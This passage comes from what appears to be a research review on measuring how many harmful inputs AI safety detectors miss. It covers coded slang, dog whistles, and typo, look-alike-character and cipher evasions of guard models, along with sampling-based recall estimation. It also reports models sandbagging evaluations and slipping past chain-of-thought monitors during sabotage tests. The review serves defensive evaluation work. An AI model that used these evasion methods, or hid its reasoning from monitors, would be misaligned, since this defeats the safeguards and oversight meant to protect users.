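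Newer language models did better, which Cui and colleagues attribute to more recent knowledge, but newer models have also improved in other ways. The last two rows are a cleaner comparison. Web search barely changed the results for terms the original model had known, but added nine points for terms it hadn't. One of the unknown terms became an insult after a television gala in February 2024, four months after Qwen's training data ended, and the original model made up a meaning for it. The published accuracy of the version with search implies that it wrongly flagged only 2 of the 134 harmless sentences.

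However, the researchers accepted a term only if its harmful meaning appeared among the top Google results, so the test excludes slang too new for its meaning to appear there.

Older slang causes a different problem, because many of its words also have ordinary meanings. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter, Samori and colleagues, 2026) examined all 5,895 tweets containing "smack" in a sample from September 2022. Only 28 were about opioids, so flagging every tweet with the word would be wrong more than 99 per cent of the time. GPT-5 found 25 of the 28 and flagged five others, all of which the human annotator had marked "unsure". Gemini 2.5 Pro found 27 but flagged 45 others.

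How fast does recall fall as language changes? *HALTT* (2026) cites studies in which hate-speech classifiers did much worse on text written long before or after their training data. *Hatevolution* (2025) proposes calculating a model's F1 separately for each year and averaging the results:

time-sensitive F1 = (F1 in year 1 + F1 in year 2 + ... + F1 in year T) / T

The yearly scores matter as well as the average, because a model that scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in successive years has the same average as one that scores 0.75 every year. How fast scores decline probably also depends on where the slang comes from. Cui and colleagues found that terms from films, television and livestreams were the hardest to detect and terms from folk culture the easiest, presumably because the folk terms are older and were already in the training data.

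### Dog whistles

Commercial moderation often misses hate speech that contains no offensive words. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), the automatic filter on the streaming site Twitch caught 22 per cent of hateful messages overall, but only 6 and 7 per cent in two datasets of implicit hate. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that several commercial services rely heavily on the names of social groups. These services wrongly flag harmless texts that contain the names and miss hateful texts that use unfamiliar names for the same groups.

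In *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots' safety training reacts to dog whistles. They wrote 50 prompt templates, such as one asking how the model would join an online discussion of a given term, and filled them with either dog whistles or openly offensive words. On average, ten models produced harmful replies to the dog-whistle prompts about four times as often as to the openly offensive ones.

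The size of that difference depends partly on the scoring. A reply to a dog-whistle prompt counted as harmful if it looked innocent but was harmful to a reader who knew the hidden meaning, and most of the harmful replies were of this kind. A model could therefore fail by taking the term literally and writing a friendly story around it, which is a milder failure than writing open abuse.

Moderators can list the dog whistles they know. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2025) tested whether programs can find others. The researchers gave each program a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts and had it search for the rest. On posts from Reddit, Gab and Twitter, existing methods had F-scores below 5 per cent. The F-score here is an average of precision and recall that gives more weight to precision. The researchers' own method scored 2 to 20 points higher.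 It searches for posts similar in meaning to those with known dog whistles, and in one version a language model picks out suspicious expressions.

These scores may be too low, because any genuine dog whistle that a program found counted against its precision if it was missing from the researchers' list. The language models were also small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

Recent models do better when asked directly whether a text contains coded language. In *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered correctly for 78.5 per cent of texts, and for 84.3 per cent when the prompt included a detailed classification of the ways people encode meaning. It had more trouble finding the coded words themselves, marking 48 per cent of them without the classification and 62 per cent with it. With the classification, precision fell from 79 to 71 per cent.

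### Typing errors, disguised keywords and ciphers

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, ran one of the broadest tests of altered text. They took 100 plainly unsafe English prompts and changed them in four ways: typing errors in the keywords, disguised keywords (for example, with look-alike characters), ciphers, and veiled wording such as euphemisms and metaphors. They tested 13 guard models and one general model, Mistral 7B, which they prompted in two different ways, giving 15 sets of results.

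The typing errors had five variants, the disguises six and the ciphers three. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts missed. "Any variant" counts a prompt as missed if at least one of its variants got past the guard.

| Change | Average, single variant | Average, any variant | Llama Guard 3 8B, any variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | – | 1% |
| Typing errors | 11–20% | 31% | 20% |
| Disguised keywords | 13–28% | 42% | 32% |
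| Ciphers | 52–82% | 92% | 100% |
| Veiled wording | 30% | – | 32% |

The researchers wrote the veiled versions by hand because automatic rewriting often changed the meaning. Each prompt had only one veiled version, so the 30 per cent figure can be compared with those in the first column. On that comparison, veiled wording hurt performance more than any typing error or disguise.

Four guards from IBM's Granite Guardian series missed at most 7 per cent of the harmful prompts in any variant, including those with typing errors or disguised words. But Bassani and Sanchez also altered 100 safe prompts, and the Granite guards flagged 92 to 99 per cent of these when the keywords contained look-alike characters. The guards had apparently learnt to treat strange spelling itself as a sign of harm.

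The same check shows how poorly the guards decoded the ciphers. If a guard can decode a cipher, its recall (the share of unsafe prompts it flags) should be well above its false positive rate (the share of safe prompts it flags). The difference averaged 92 percentage points on unaltered prompts, but was at most 28 points for any combination of guard and cipher. In Morse code, no guard flagged a larger share of the unsafe prompts than of the safe ones. Some guards flagged every message in Morse code and others flagged none, so even a recall of 100 per cent was not evidence that a guard had decoded the prompts.

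The letter-shift cipher was a partial exception. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 26 of the unsafe prompts and 3 of the safe ones, so it must have detected some of their content.

Bassani and Sanchez cite earlier work in which general-purpose language models could decode such ciphers, so a chatbot may be able to decode a message that its guard cannot. They did not test whether any chatbot answered the altered prompts. The guards they tested all date from early 2025 or before and have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Larger and newer guards may decode ciphers better.

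### Reading a private code from context

A private code is harder to study, because researchers can't collect examples of a code they don't know. Carpenter and colleagues simulated new slang instead. They took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 other tweets, each containing one of eight ambiguous words such as "smack", and replaced that word with the name of a Pokémon character. They used the same replacements in both groups, so the name alone did not show whether a tweet was about drugs.

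Replacing the original slang in the tweets reduced the accuracy of four language models from between 90 and 100 per cent to an average of 78 per cent. The models still found 59 per cent of the opioid tweets on average, with a false positive rate of about 2 per cent. The recall of a word list from the US Drug Enforcement Administration fell from 95 to 10 per cent.

So the rest of the sentence often reveals what an unknown word means. But the researchers could only include tweets they recognised as being about opioids, and when a word was ambiguous, they had to rely on context. Tweets with less revealing context would be harder for the models too. Someone deliberately hiding the topic could also avoid the surrounding words that reveal it.

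Writers who use code words to evade detection can't hide their meaning too well if they want a large audience. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, measured this trade-off on 20 sentences of COVID misinformation, replacing up to five important words in each. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, failed to recognise half of the sentences as misinformation once about 2.7 words were replaced. But when the same model had to reconstruct the original words, a single code word reduced its success rate to about 40 per cent. A reader who doesn't know the code may therefore be unable to work out the exact meaning of a sentence that the detector still recognises as misinformation.

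The readers in this experiment were language models, and Fillies and colleagues point out that people with shared knowledge can follow more heavily altered text. A private code avoids the trade-off because its only intended reader already has the key.

### A limit for every text classifier

Suppose the parents from the earlier example, who say "the kettle is on" when their child has a fever, send one message every evening, either "the kettle is on" or "the bath is running". They send the kettle message on 60 per cent of fever evenings, and on 40 per cent of other evenings because they really are making tea. A detector that flags the kettle message has a recall of 60 per cent and a false positive rate of 40 per cent, a difference of 20 percentage points. No detector that receives only the message can achieve a larger difference.

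In general, let P(x | fever) be the probability of text x when the child has a fever, and P(x | other) its probability when the child does not. For any text classifier,

recall − false positive rate ≤ ½ × (sum over all texts x of |P(x | fever) − P(x | other)|)

Here the right-hand side is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. If the parents sent each message equally often on both kinds of evening, the right-hand side would be zero, and no amount of training data or computing power would help.

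A public cipher does not change this limit if every encoded text can be decoded exactly, because encoded harmful and harmless texts are then as different from each other as the originals. The guards therefore failed on ciphers because they could not read the encoded text, even though it still contained all the information in the original.

With a private code, the information needed to recognise the meaning may be missing unless something else in the text supplies it. The code may be easy to guess, as it would be if the parents said "the radiator is on". The context may also reveal the meaning, for example if the next message mentions paracetamol. Unusual patterns can help too, such as five messages about a kettle between two and four in the morning. A detector that receives the whole conversation can therefore reach a higher maximum accuracy than one that receives each message separately.

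Statistical clues often show only that a message is unusual, not what it means, so a detector that flags everything unusual will raise the same kind of false alarms as the Granite guards do.

### Could a probe read the code?

A probe can't identify the meaning of a private code if neither the input nor the host model's training contains the key, because the host computes its activations from that input. A probe can have an advantage over a separate guard model when the host has already decoded the message. If a chatbot gives fever advice in reply to "the kettle is on" in one conversation and talks about tea in another, its activations must differ before the replies do. The host may also have received information that the guard didn't, such as an earlier message that set up the code.

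But a probe trained on plain text may not detect that difference. Suppose the host has only two activations per text. Plain fever questions are at (4, 0) and other plain questions at (0, 0), and training gives w = (1, 0) and b = −2. The scores are 2 and −2, so the probe separates the two groups perfectly. Now suppose the host represents coded fever questions as (1, 3) and other coded questions as (1, 0). Both score −1, so the probe can't separate them, although the second activation alone would. The host may also decode the message only while it writes its reply, after the last token the probe uses.

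The evidence so far is indirect. Aziz and colleagues found that a direction learnt from ten languages still ranked obviously harmful prompts above harmless ones in most other languages, which is encouraging. Schwarz's experiment with inserted spaces is less so, because the probe ranked the altered requests less accurately even though the host model could still read them. However, the probe also received less of each text than the host did.

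The host model's task may also affect how well a probe works. David and Fomin's probes worked better when an added instruction made the model classify the message, so a model that only receives a coded message may not represent its harmfulness as clearly as one that has to judge it.

To test this directly, researchers could put harmful and harmless requests into the same cipher and keep only those that the host model can demonstrably decode. They could then compare a probe trained on plain text with one trained on encoded examples, at several layers and at several points in the reply. If only the second probe worked, the activations would contain the meaning, but in a place that the plain-text probe doesn't measure.

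### When a model's own reasoning is hard to read

Language models can also write unreadable text. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers use monitors to check these steps for signs of dangerous plans. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists two requirements for this monitoring. A human must be able to follow the written reasoning (legibility), and the written reasoning must include all the reasoning the model needed for its answer (coverage).

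Some models have produced very odd text. A commenter on the online post *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes OpenAI's o3 as writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that this is an efficient shorthand, since there would be little reason to repeat a word. On this view, o3's language drifted because nothing in its training rewarded ordinary English. A monitor would lose little by ignoring such passages unless the model uses them to reason, in which case the monitor would miss part of the reasoning.

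Evidence from open models is weaker than it first seemed. An earlier paper reported frequent gibberish in the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the experiment on 100 science questions, with a different company running the model. The share of reasoning texts that a GPT-4o judge scored as highly illegible fell from 20 per cent to zero, and correct answers rose from 37 to 41 per cent. A faulty installation probably caused most of the gibberish. The earlier paper's author found this convincing, but added that illegible text might still help a model reason, even if legible text would help more. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also reports difficulty reproducing the behaviour in open models.

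A monitor can also fail when every sentence is in plain English. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reasoning can look coherent but skip steps that only a strong model can fill in. This matters because developers often use cheaper, weaker models as monitors.

Models leaving information out of their written reasoning currently seems to be a bigger problem than models writing it in code. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

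A text classifier cannot recover reasoning that the model never wrote down, even if it can read many codes. A probe might recover it, because the model still has to compute its decision, but the sandbagging probe in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* failed when the model did not write its reasoning down.

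## How can missed cases be counted when nobody knows their form?

To calculate a detector's recall, testers need to know how many cases it missed. They can count the misses in a labelled test set, but the set contains only cases that somebody wrote, searched for or recognised in a log. If the health service builds a test set by searching its messages for "fever", "temperature" and "burning up", the set won't contain "the kettle is on". The detector could find 95 per cent of the fever questions in the set and still miss every question in a form that nobody thought of. Kim and Kang's tests on new names and Fomin's tests on left-out datasets are harder, but they also consist of cases that somebody had already found.

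Counting user complaints would leave out some missed cases, because some users do not report content they were looking for. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in describing how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates how much of what its users see breaks its rules. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon has even less reason to report the answer.

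Lawyers have worked on this problem for decades. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over all its relevant documents, and the search for them, known as e-discovery, can involve millions of emails. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, recount a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched a collection about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75 per cent of the relevant documents. On average, they had found 20 per cent. Their results looked good because 79 per cent of the documents they retrieved were relevant (their precision), but they could not see what share of all the relevant documents they had found (their recall).

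### Checking what the detector let through

The most direct way to find missed cases is to check a random sample of the items the detector did not flag. This works without knowing what the missed cases look like, because any given coded request is as likely to be drawn as any given plain one. In e-discovery this is called an elusion test, and elusion is the share of unflagged items that are true cases.

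Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 prompts in a month. The detector flags 500, and reviewers find that 80 of these are harmful. They then check 3,000 random prompts from the 999,500 that the detector did not flag, and none is harmful. If a share p of the unflagged prompts were harmful, the probability of such a clean sample would be (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number checked. The largest p that still gives a clean sample at least 5 per cent of the time is

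upper bound ≈ 3 / n

With n = 3,000, the bound is 0.1 per cent, or about 1,000 missed cases. Recall could therefore be as low as 80 / 1,080, or 7 per cent. The table shows how the bound changes with sample size.

| Unflagged prompts checked, none harmful | Missed cases, upper bound | Recall, lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 21% |
| 37,500 | 80 | 50% |
| 150,000 | 20 | 80% |

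So it takes about 37,500 samples, with no missed cases among them, to show that the detector finds at least half of the harmful prompts. Even a good detector might fail this test. If its true recall were 80 per cent, there would be 20 missed cases, and a sample of 37,500 would include at least one of them 53 per cent of the time.

Grossman and Cormack use a slightly stricter bound of about 3.7 / n because they calculate a two-sided interval. They also warn that elusion alone does not measure recall. If 1 per cent of the documents are relevant, a review that finds none of them has zero recall but an elusion of only 1 per cent. With 160 harmful prompts in the million, a detector that never flagged anything would have an elusion of 0.016 per cent.

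Many e-discovery teams nevertheless rely on a sample of about 2,400, because it estimates any percentage to within 2 percentage points. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on the exact number 2,399. In the chatbot example, 2 percentage points of the unflagged traffic is about 20,000 prompts, or 250 times the number of harmful prompts the detector found. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, conclude that such samples can reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (2024) tried the elusion test recommended by one software provider and got inconsistent and improbably high recall estimates.

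Small samples tend to overstate a detector's recall. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives the example of a search that returns 2,000 documents, 1,000 of them relevant, and leaves 3,000 relevant documents among the other 100,000. True recall is 25 per cent. If testers check 100 documents from each group, their estimates average 31 per cent, and about one time in twenty they find no relevant document in the second group and report a recall of 100 per cent. If they checked only 10 documents from the second group, this would happen 74 per cent of the time. Webber notes that people who test their own searches therefore have an incentive to check as few documents as possible, unless they must also report a confidence interval.

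*In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (Gilbert, 2018), a US court order, required a fuller test. A party that selected documents with software had to check three random samples. An expert labels all 3,000 documents in mixed order, without knowing which group each came from. The group sizes and results below are invented.

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
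|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted as relevant | 10,000 | 500 | 350 | 7,000 |
| Rejected by a human reviewer | 20,000 | 500 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Excluded by the software | 500,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 1,000 |

Estimated recall is 7,000 / 10,000, or 70 per cent. But the last estimate depends on four documents, and the true number in that group could easily be from 270 to 2,560. That uncertainty alone means recall could be between 61 and 75 per cent.

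Under the order, a recall estimate of 70 to 80 per cent is consistent with an adequate review but does not prove it. The parties must also consider whether the missed documents are new and important or repeat what the review had found. The same question matters for a safety detector. Twenty missed copies of a known jailbreak are less worrying than one missed request in a code nobody has seen before, although they lower recall more.

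The order also assumes that earlier steps, such as a keyword search, have left the collection complete. If they haven't, the losses compound. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a keyword search with 70 per cent recall, software with 80 per cent and human reviewers with 75 per cent, which together find only 42 per cent of the relevant documents. Similarly, if a probe decides which prompts a guard model will check, the guard's recall on those prompts leaves out any harmful prompts the probe missed.

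Systematic reviews of scientific literature use the same kind of sample, but their task is easier because relevant articles are common. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a literature review by a single author, applied a screening rule to 2,710 records, keeping 1,870 and discarding 840. A second rater then labelled 120 records from each group without knowing the rule's decisions. The review estimates that the rule discarded 77 eligible records, or 6.2 per cent of all eligible records in the pool, which corresponds to 11 of the 120 discarded records in the sample. Allowing for sampling error, the number is roughly 44 to 132, so the rule kept between 90 and 96 per cent of eligible records. Almost half of the pool was eligible, so 240 labels were enough for a useful estimate. The labels could not reveal eligible articles that the database searches had missed.

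### Sampling more where misses are likely

Random sampling is expensive when cases are rare. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculate how many labels it takes to estimate a share p to within 20 per cent of its value, with 95 per cent confidence:

n ≈ 96 × (1 − p) / p

If one item in a thousand is a missed case, the formula gives about 96,000 labels. If the chatbot's detector missed 80 prompts, the formula would give 1.2 million labels, more than the whole month's traffic.

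Testers can use fewer labels by sampling more heavily from the prompts that are likely to be harmful. In stratified sampling, they use a classifier's scores to divide the unflagged items into groups, check a random sample from each group and weight the results by group size. The scores only affect which items are sampled, and people judge whether those items are harmful, so a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. When Wei and colleagues used this method to estimate how many personal attacks remained visible on six Reddit forums, it reduced the number of labels needed by 15 to 42 per cent. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) used it to estimate recall in a search for paragraphs about wages, and reduced the spread of the estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

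Pinterest gives every item its own probability of selection, which is proportional to

number of views × (risk score + small constant)

Dobi and colleagues then divide each item's contribution to the estimate by its probability of selection. An item with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much, so high-risk items do not inflate the result. For the same number of labels, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. The small constant gives even items with a very low score some chance of selection.

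Suppose that 9,500 of the chatbot's unflagged prompts score just below the threshold and the other 990,000 score far below it. Testers who can label 3,000 prompts take 2,000 from the first group and 1,000 from the second. They find 8 harmful prompts in the first sample, which suggests 38 in that group, and none in the second. With the 80 harmful prompts that were flagged, this gives an estimated recall of 80 / 118, or 68 per cent. A simple random sample of 3,000 would have included only about 29 prompts from near the threshold and probably no harmful ones. Sampling more heavily near the threshold can still miss prompts written in a private code if they score far below it, where the testers labelled only about 1 prompt in 1,000.

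Suppose the low-scoring group also contains 200 requests in a private code. True recall is then 80 / 318, or 25 per cent. There is an 82 per cent chance that the 1,000 prompts labelled in that group include none of the coded requests, in which case the testers still report recall of 68 per cent. If they find one, it represents 990 prompts in the estimate, and estimated recall falls to 7 per cent. The estimated number of missed cases is correct on average over many samples, but the testers have only one. Concentrating labels near the threshold also weakened the guarantee for the other prompts. With 1,000 labels that found nothing harmful, instead of 3,000, up to 3,000 harmful prompts could remain in the low-scoring group.

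Dobi and colleagues simulated a risk score that gradually got worse at recognising violations. The estimates stayed unbiased, but the range of repeated estimates widened by up to 63 per cent. A tester with a single sample has to infer that range from the labels. If the sample contains none of the coded requests, a standard confidence interval will not reflect them.

Some methods fit a curve to the scores and use the scores in place of missing labels. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) warns that one such method makes strong assumptions about how scores relate to labels and can give biased results. A curve based on the assumption that hardly any harmful prompts score low will produce a low count of missed cases, however many codes are in use.

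### When labelling errors outnumber the cases

So far, the labels have been perfect. In practice, people and language models both mislabel some prompts, and even a very low error rate matters when true cases are rare. If r is the labeller's recall, f its false positive rate and p the true share of harmful prompts, then

measured share = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Dobi and colleagues give an example in which 0.1 per cent of prompts are harmful and 0.1 per cent of harmless prompts are wrongly labelled harmful. About half of the prompts labelled harmful would then be harmless.

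The chatbot's unflagged traffic is a more extreme case. If it contains 80 harmful prompts, a random sample of 37,500 should include about 3 of them. A labeller with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent will also label about 37 harmless prompts as harmful. Scaling these labels up to all the unflagged traffic without correcting for the errors would give an estimate of more than 1,000 missed cases instead of 80.

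If testers know the error rates, they can solve the equation for p, a method known as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

p = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

With r = 90 per cent, the measured share in this example is 0.1072 per cent, and the correction gives the right answer, 0.008 per cent. But if the testers believe that f is 0.09 per cent when it is really 0.10, the corrected number of missed cases is about 190, and if they believe it is 0.11, the result is negative. Measuring f to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 384,000 labelled harmless prompts, ten times as many as in the sample. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for cases of harm in pregnancy, calls such corrected counts meaningless when only about one report in a thousand is a true case. It therefore applies the correction only to reports picked out by an initial screening, 78 per cent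 of which were true cases, and separately estimates how many cases the screening missed.

For the chatbot, a better remedy is to have experts recheck every positive label. Forty prompts are few enough for several people to read carefully, and rechecking them would remove most of the false positives. Dobi and colleagues do something similar when a measurement rises suddenly.

Checking the positives does not recover harmful prompts that the labeller mistook for harmless ones. If a language model labels the sample, it may miss the same slang and ciphers that the detector missed. Human labellers would also label "the kettle is on" as harmless if they saw only that message. A random sample can include forms that nobody knew in advance, but they are counted only if the labeller recognises them as harmful.

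Labellers who see one item at a time are at a particular disadvantage. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examined wrong labels in a large collection of documents. An earlier sample had put the error rate at 8.1 per cent, but a review of every training document found 8.97 per cent, a larger difference than sampling error would explain. This may be because reviewers can spot some errors only by comparing many documents. Similarly, private codes may show only in the pattern of a whole conversation.

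### Comparing two detectors

Testers can also estimate the number of missed cases from the overlap between two detectors, using the same formula as for the two nurses' lists of fever names. Suppose detector A finds 80 harmful prompts, detector B finds 60, and both find 48 of the same prompts. The estimated total is 80 × 60 / 48 = 100. Together the detectors found 92 different prompts, so both missed about 8, and A's estimated recall is 80 per cent. Testers need to label only the prompts that at least one detector flagged.

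The formula assumes that the detectors make their mistakes independently. Chatterjee and Bhuyan (2017), in *On the estimation of population size*, note that this is often untrue of real data. It is especially unlikely for two safety detectors, because developers often train them on the same public datasets and may build them on similar language models.

Suppose there are 100 harmful prompts, but 13 are in codes that neither detector can read. If the detectors are independent on the other 87, the expected overlap is 80 × 60 / 87, or about 55. The formula then gives a total of 4,800 / 55 = 87, and A's recall appears to be 92 per cent when it is really 80. The formula correctly counts the prompts that the detectors had some chance of finding. It would give the same answer if there were 1,300 coded prompts instead of 13, because prompts that neither detector can find don't change either detector's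 count or the overlap.

A confidence interval does not protect against this error, because it reflects only chance variation and is calculated as if the assumptions were true. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) reports a simulation in which the 95 per cent intervals from two established estimators of this kind never contained the true value.

Using very different detectors, such as a word list and a probe, should help. But if they tend to catch different requests, the formula will overestimate the missed cases, as it did for the nurses who recorded different kinds of names. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) describes how to guarantee independence by replacing the second detector with a random sample of the whole population. A's recall is then the share of harmful prompts in the sample that A also flagged.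 However, random sampling again requires a lot of labelling. If 160 prompts in a million are harmful, testers would need to label about 625,000 prompts to find 100 harmful ones.

### Estimating the share of new forms

Even when testers can't count the missed cases, they can estimate how often new forms turn up. Suppose they sort the chatbot's 80 known harmful prompts by form, and 12 forms occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimator, which *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) traces to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on German ciphers in the Second World War, is

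chance that the next case has a new form ≈ forms seen exactly once / cases seen

Here the result is 12 / 80, or 15 per cent. To see why the formula works, suppose we remove one of the 80 prompts at random and treat it as the next case. Its form is absent from the other 79 only if it occurred once, and the chance of picking such a prompt is 12 in 80. The formula estimates the missing mass, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines as the total probability of everything absent from the sample.

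The estimate is fairly accurate even for small samples, if the cases are independent draws from the same source. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the average squared error for a sample of n cases is at most about 0.62 / n, whatever the distribution of forms. For 80 prompts, this means a typical error of no more than 9 percentage points.

The result can be combined with a test that scores familiar and new forms separately to give a rough forecast of recall. For example, BioBERT finds about 93 per cent of disease names in familiar forms and 75 per cent in new ones. If a detector performs the same way and 15 per cent of future cases have a new form, its recall should be about 90 per cent (0.85 × 93 + 0.15 × 75).

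The singletons can also suggest how many forms are still unseen. Chao's estimator puts the number at no less than

(forms seen once)² / (2 × forms seen twice)

If 12 forms occur once and 6 occur twice, the estimate is 12² / (2 × 6), or at least 12 forms not yet seen. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses this approach to estimate how many relevant documents reviewers have yet to find. In its simulations, stopping rules based on the estimate worked well.

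The main problem for a safety detector is that the detector itself found the 80 prompts, so the "next case" in the formula is the next case that it finds. The estimate of 15 per cent therefore leaves out any form that the detector never flags. To include such forms, testers have to start from random traffic. *Optimal discovery* describes a version of the formula for this, which divides the number of interesting items seen exactly once by the total number of items drawn. If 37,500 random unflagged prompts contain three harmful ones, each in a different form, the chance that the next unflagged prompt is harmful and in yet another form is about 3 / 37,500, or 80 in a million.

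The estimate also depends on what counts as a form. If every difference in spelling makes a new form, nearly all forms occur only once and the estimate approaches 100 per cent. If each language counts as a single form, there may be no forms that occur only once. Copied prompts can also make the estimate too low. Suppose one user sent 40 of the 80 prompts from a single template that nobody else used. Counting these copies as one prompt leaves 41 prompts and 13 forms that occur only once, so the estimate rises from 15 to 32 per cent.

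### When future cases differ from past ones

All these estimates describe the traffic from which the sample came. Some researchers try to extrapolate from a small test to much heavier use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each test query makes the model behave in some undesired way, then examines how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. If the highest is one in a million among 100 queries, one in 100,000 among 1,000 queries and one in 10,000 among 10,000 queries, the points form a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales. Extending the line suggests that the highest probability among 10 million queries would be about one in ten.

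This can predict failures too rare to appear in the test, but only if past queries are representative of future ones. The paper expresses the hope that they are for many kinds of risk. The assumption is reasonable for people who ask ordinary questions, but much weaker for people who choose their words to defeat a detector.

Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of plainly worded harmful requests and none written in a certain code. In March, 5 per cent of harmful requests use the code, so recall is 0.95 × 90, or about 86 per cent, and a perfect random sample would give this figure. Then somebody posts the code on a forum, and by April 60 per cent of harmful requests use it. Recall falls to 0.4 × 90, or 36 per cent, although the detector hasn't changed. The March figure was correct, but it didn't measure how well the detector would withstand people trying to get past it.

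Random sampling also gives every prompt the same weight. An attacker who needs only one answer may send a single coded request in a month when users send a million prompts. A random sample of 37,500 of those prompts has less than a 4 per cent chance of including it. The request would have a negligible effect on recall, however serious its consequences.

For these reasons, testers also need to look for failures on purpose. Grossman and Cormack recommend searching for unusual relevant documents after the random sample, and compare this to the way auditors pick out suspicious accounts. Red teams do the same for safety detectors when they try codes and rewordings. Such a search can prove that a form gets past the detector, but it can't measure how common that form is. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* notes that automated searches can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and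 can miss ones that do occur by searching the wrong inputs. A developer should publish both the miss rate from random traffic and the list of forms that defeated the detector, because they provide different information.

### What a recall figure should state

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues show that a single indicator can be uninformative. They built a filter from ten keywords and applied it to 1.7 million online comments, 5.9 per cent of which were toxic. The filter classified nearly 95 per cent of the comments correctly but found only 33 per cent of the toxic ones. They argue that a report should give precision and recall separately and state who decided which items were violations and what content the figures cover.

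A dispute in e-discovery shows why these details matter. The law firm Redgrave reported that a new generative AI tool found 88 per cent of relevant documents and an older machine-learning tool found 64 per cent. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the two figures measured different things. A document found by the older tool counted only if a team of junior lawyers had also accepted it, while the newer tool's choices counted without that review.

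| | Newer tool | Older tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents the tool selected | 88% | 97% |
| Documents that the lawyers also accepted | 60% | 64% |

The older tool's 97 per cent is less impressive because the tool selected about three quarters of the whole collection. All four figures also depend on a single expert, who found 73 relevant documents in a sample of 1,000. Sampling error alone gives the headline figures ranges of 78 to 94 per cent and 52 to 75 per cent. The junior lawyers had rejected 34 per cent of the documents that this expert considered relevant, and another expert's judgements might have produced different figures.

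Labels are also unreliable if they depend on the decisions being tested. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, note that legal teams often use the same judgements to train the software, decide when to stop the review and calculate recall. A safety developer would make the same mistake by using one language model to label both the training data and the test sample. The developer should say who labelled the sample and whether they knew the detector's results.

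Suppose reviewers checked 37,500 random unflagged prompts to the chatbot and confirmed three as harmful. A useful report might then read as follows. In March, the detector flagged 500 of 1,000,000 prompts at its normal threshold, and 80 of those 500 were harmful. The false positive rate was about 0.04 per cent. From the random sample, the developer estimates that the detector missed 80 harmful prompts, so recall was 50 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 25 to 83 per cent. No earlier filter had removed any prompts. Two people labelled each prompt without knowing whether the detector had flagged it, and an expert checked every prompt that either of them considered harmful. They saw each prompt without the rest of its conversation, so the estimate excludes requests whose meaning depends on earlier messages. Two of the three missed prompts were in slang that the training data lacked,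 and one was in a cipher. In a separate test, a red team got requests past the detector in four other forms, and nobody knows how common those are.

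## Which changes in training and design widen coverage?

A developer whose detector misses slang or ciphers can train it on more surface forms, include more of the conversation or of the host model's internals in its input, give it a written definition to apply, or pass doubtful cases to a slower and better detector. Earlier sections described three narrower remedies: training a guard to score paraphrases alike, resetting a threshold with a few examples in a new language, and generating sentences for rare medical concepts. Every option has a drawback, usually more false alarms or more computing.

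### Turning written rules into many examples

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, generates training examples for its classifiers from written rules. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, call these rules a constitution. They cover permitted topics as well as forbidden ones. For chemical weapons, the rules forbid help with producing banned chemicals but permit explanations of school chemistry. The method has four steps:

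1. A language model without safety training writes requests on every listed topic, and then answers to them.
2. Another language model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
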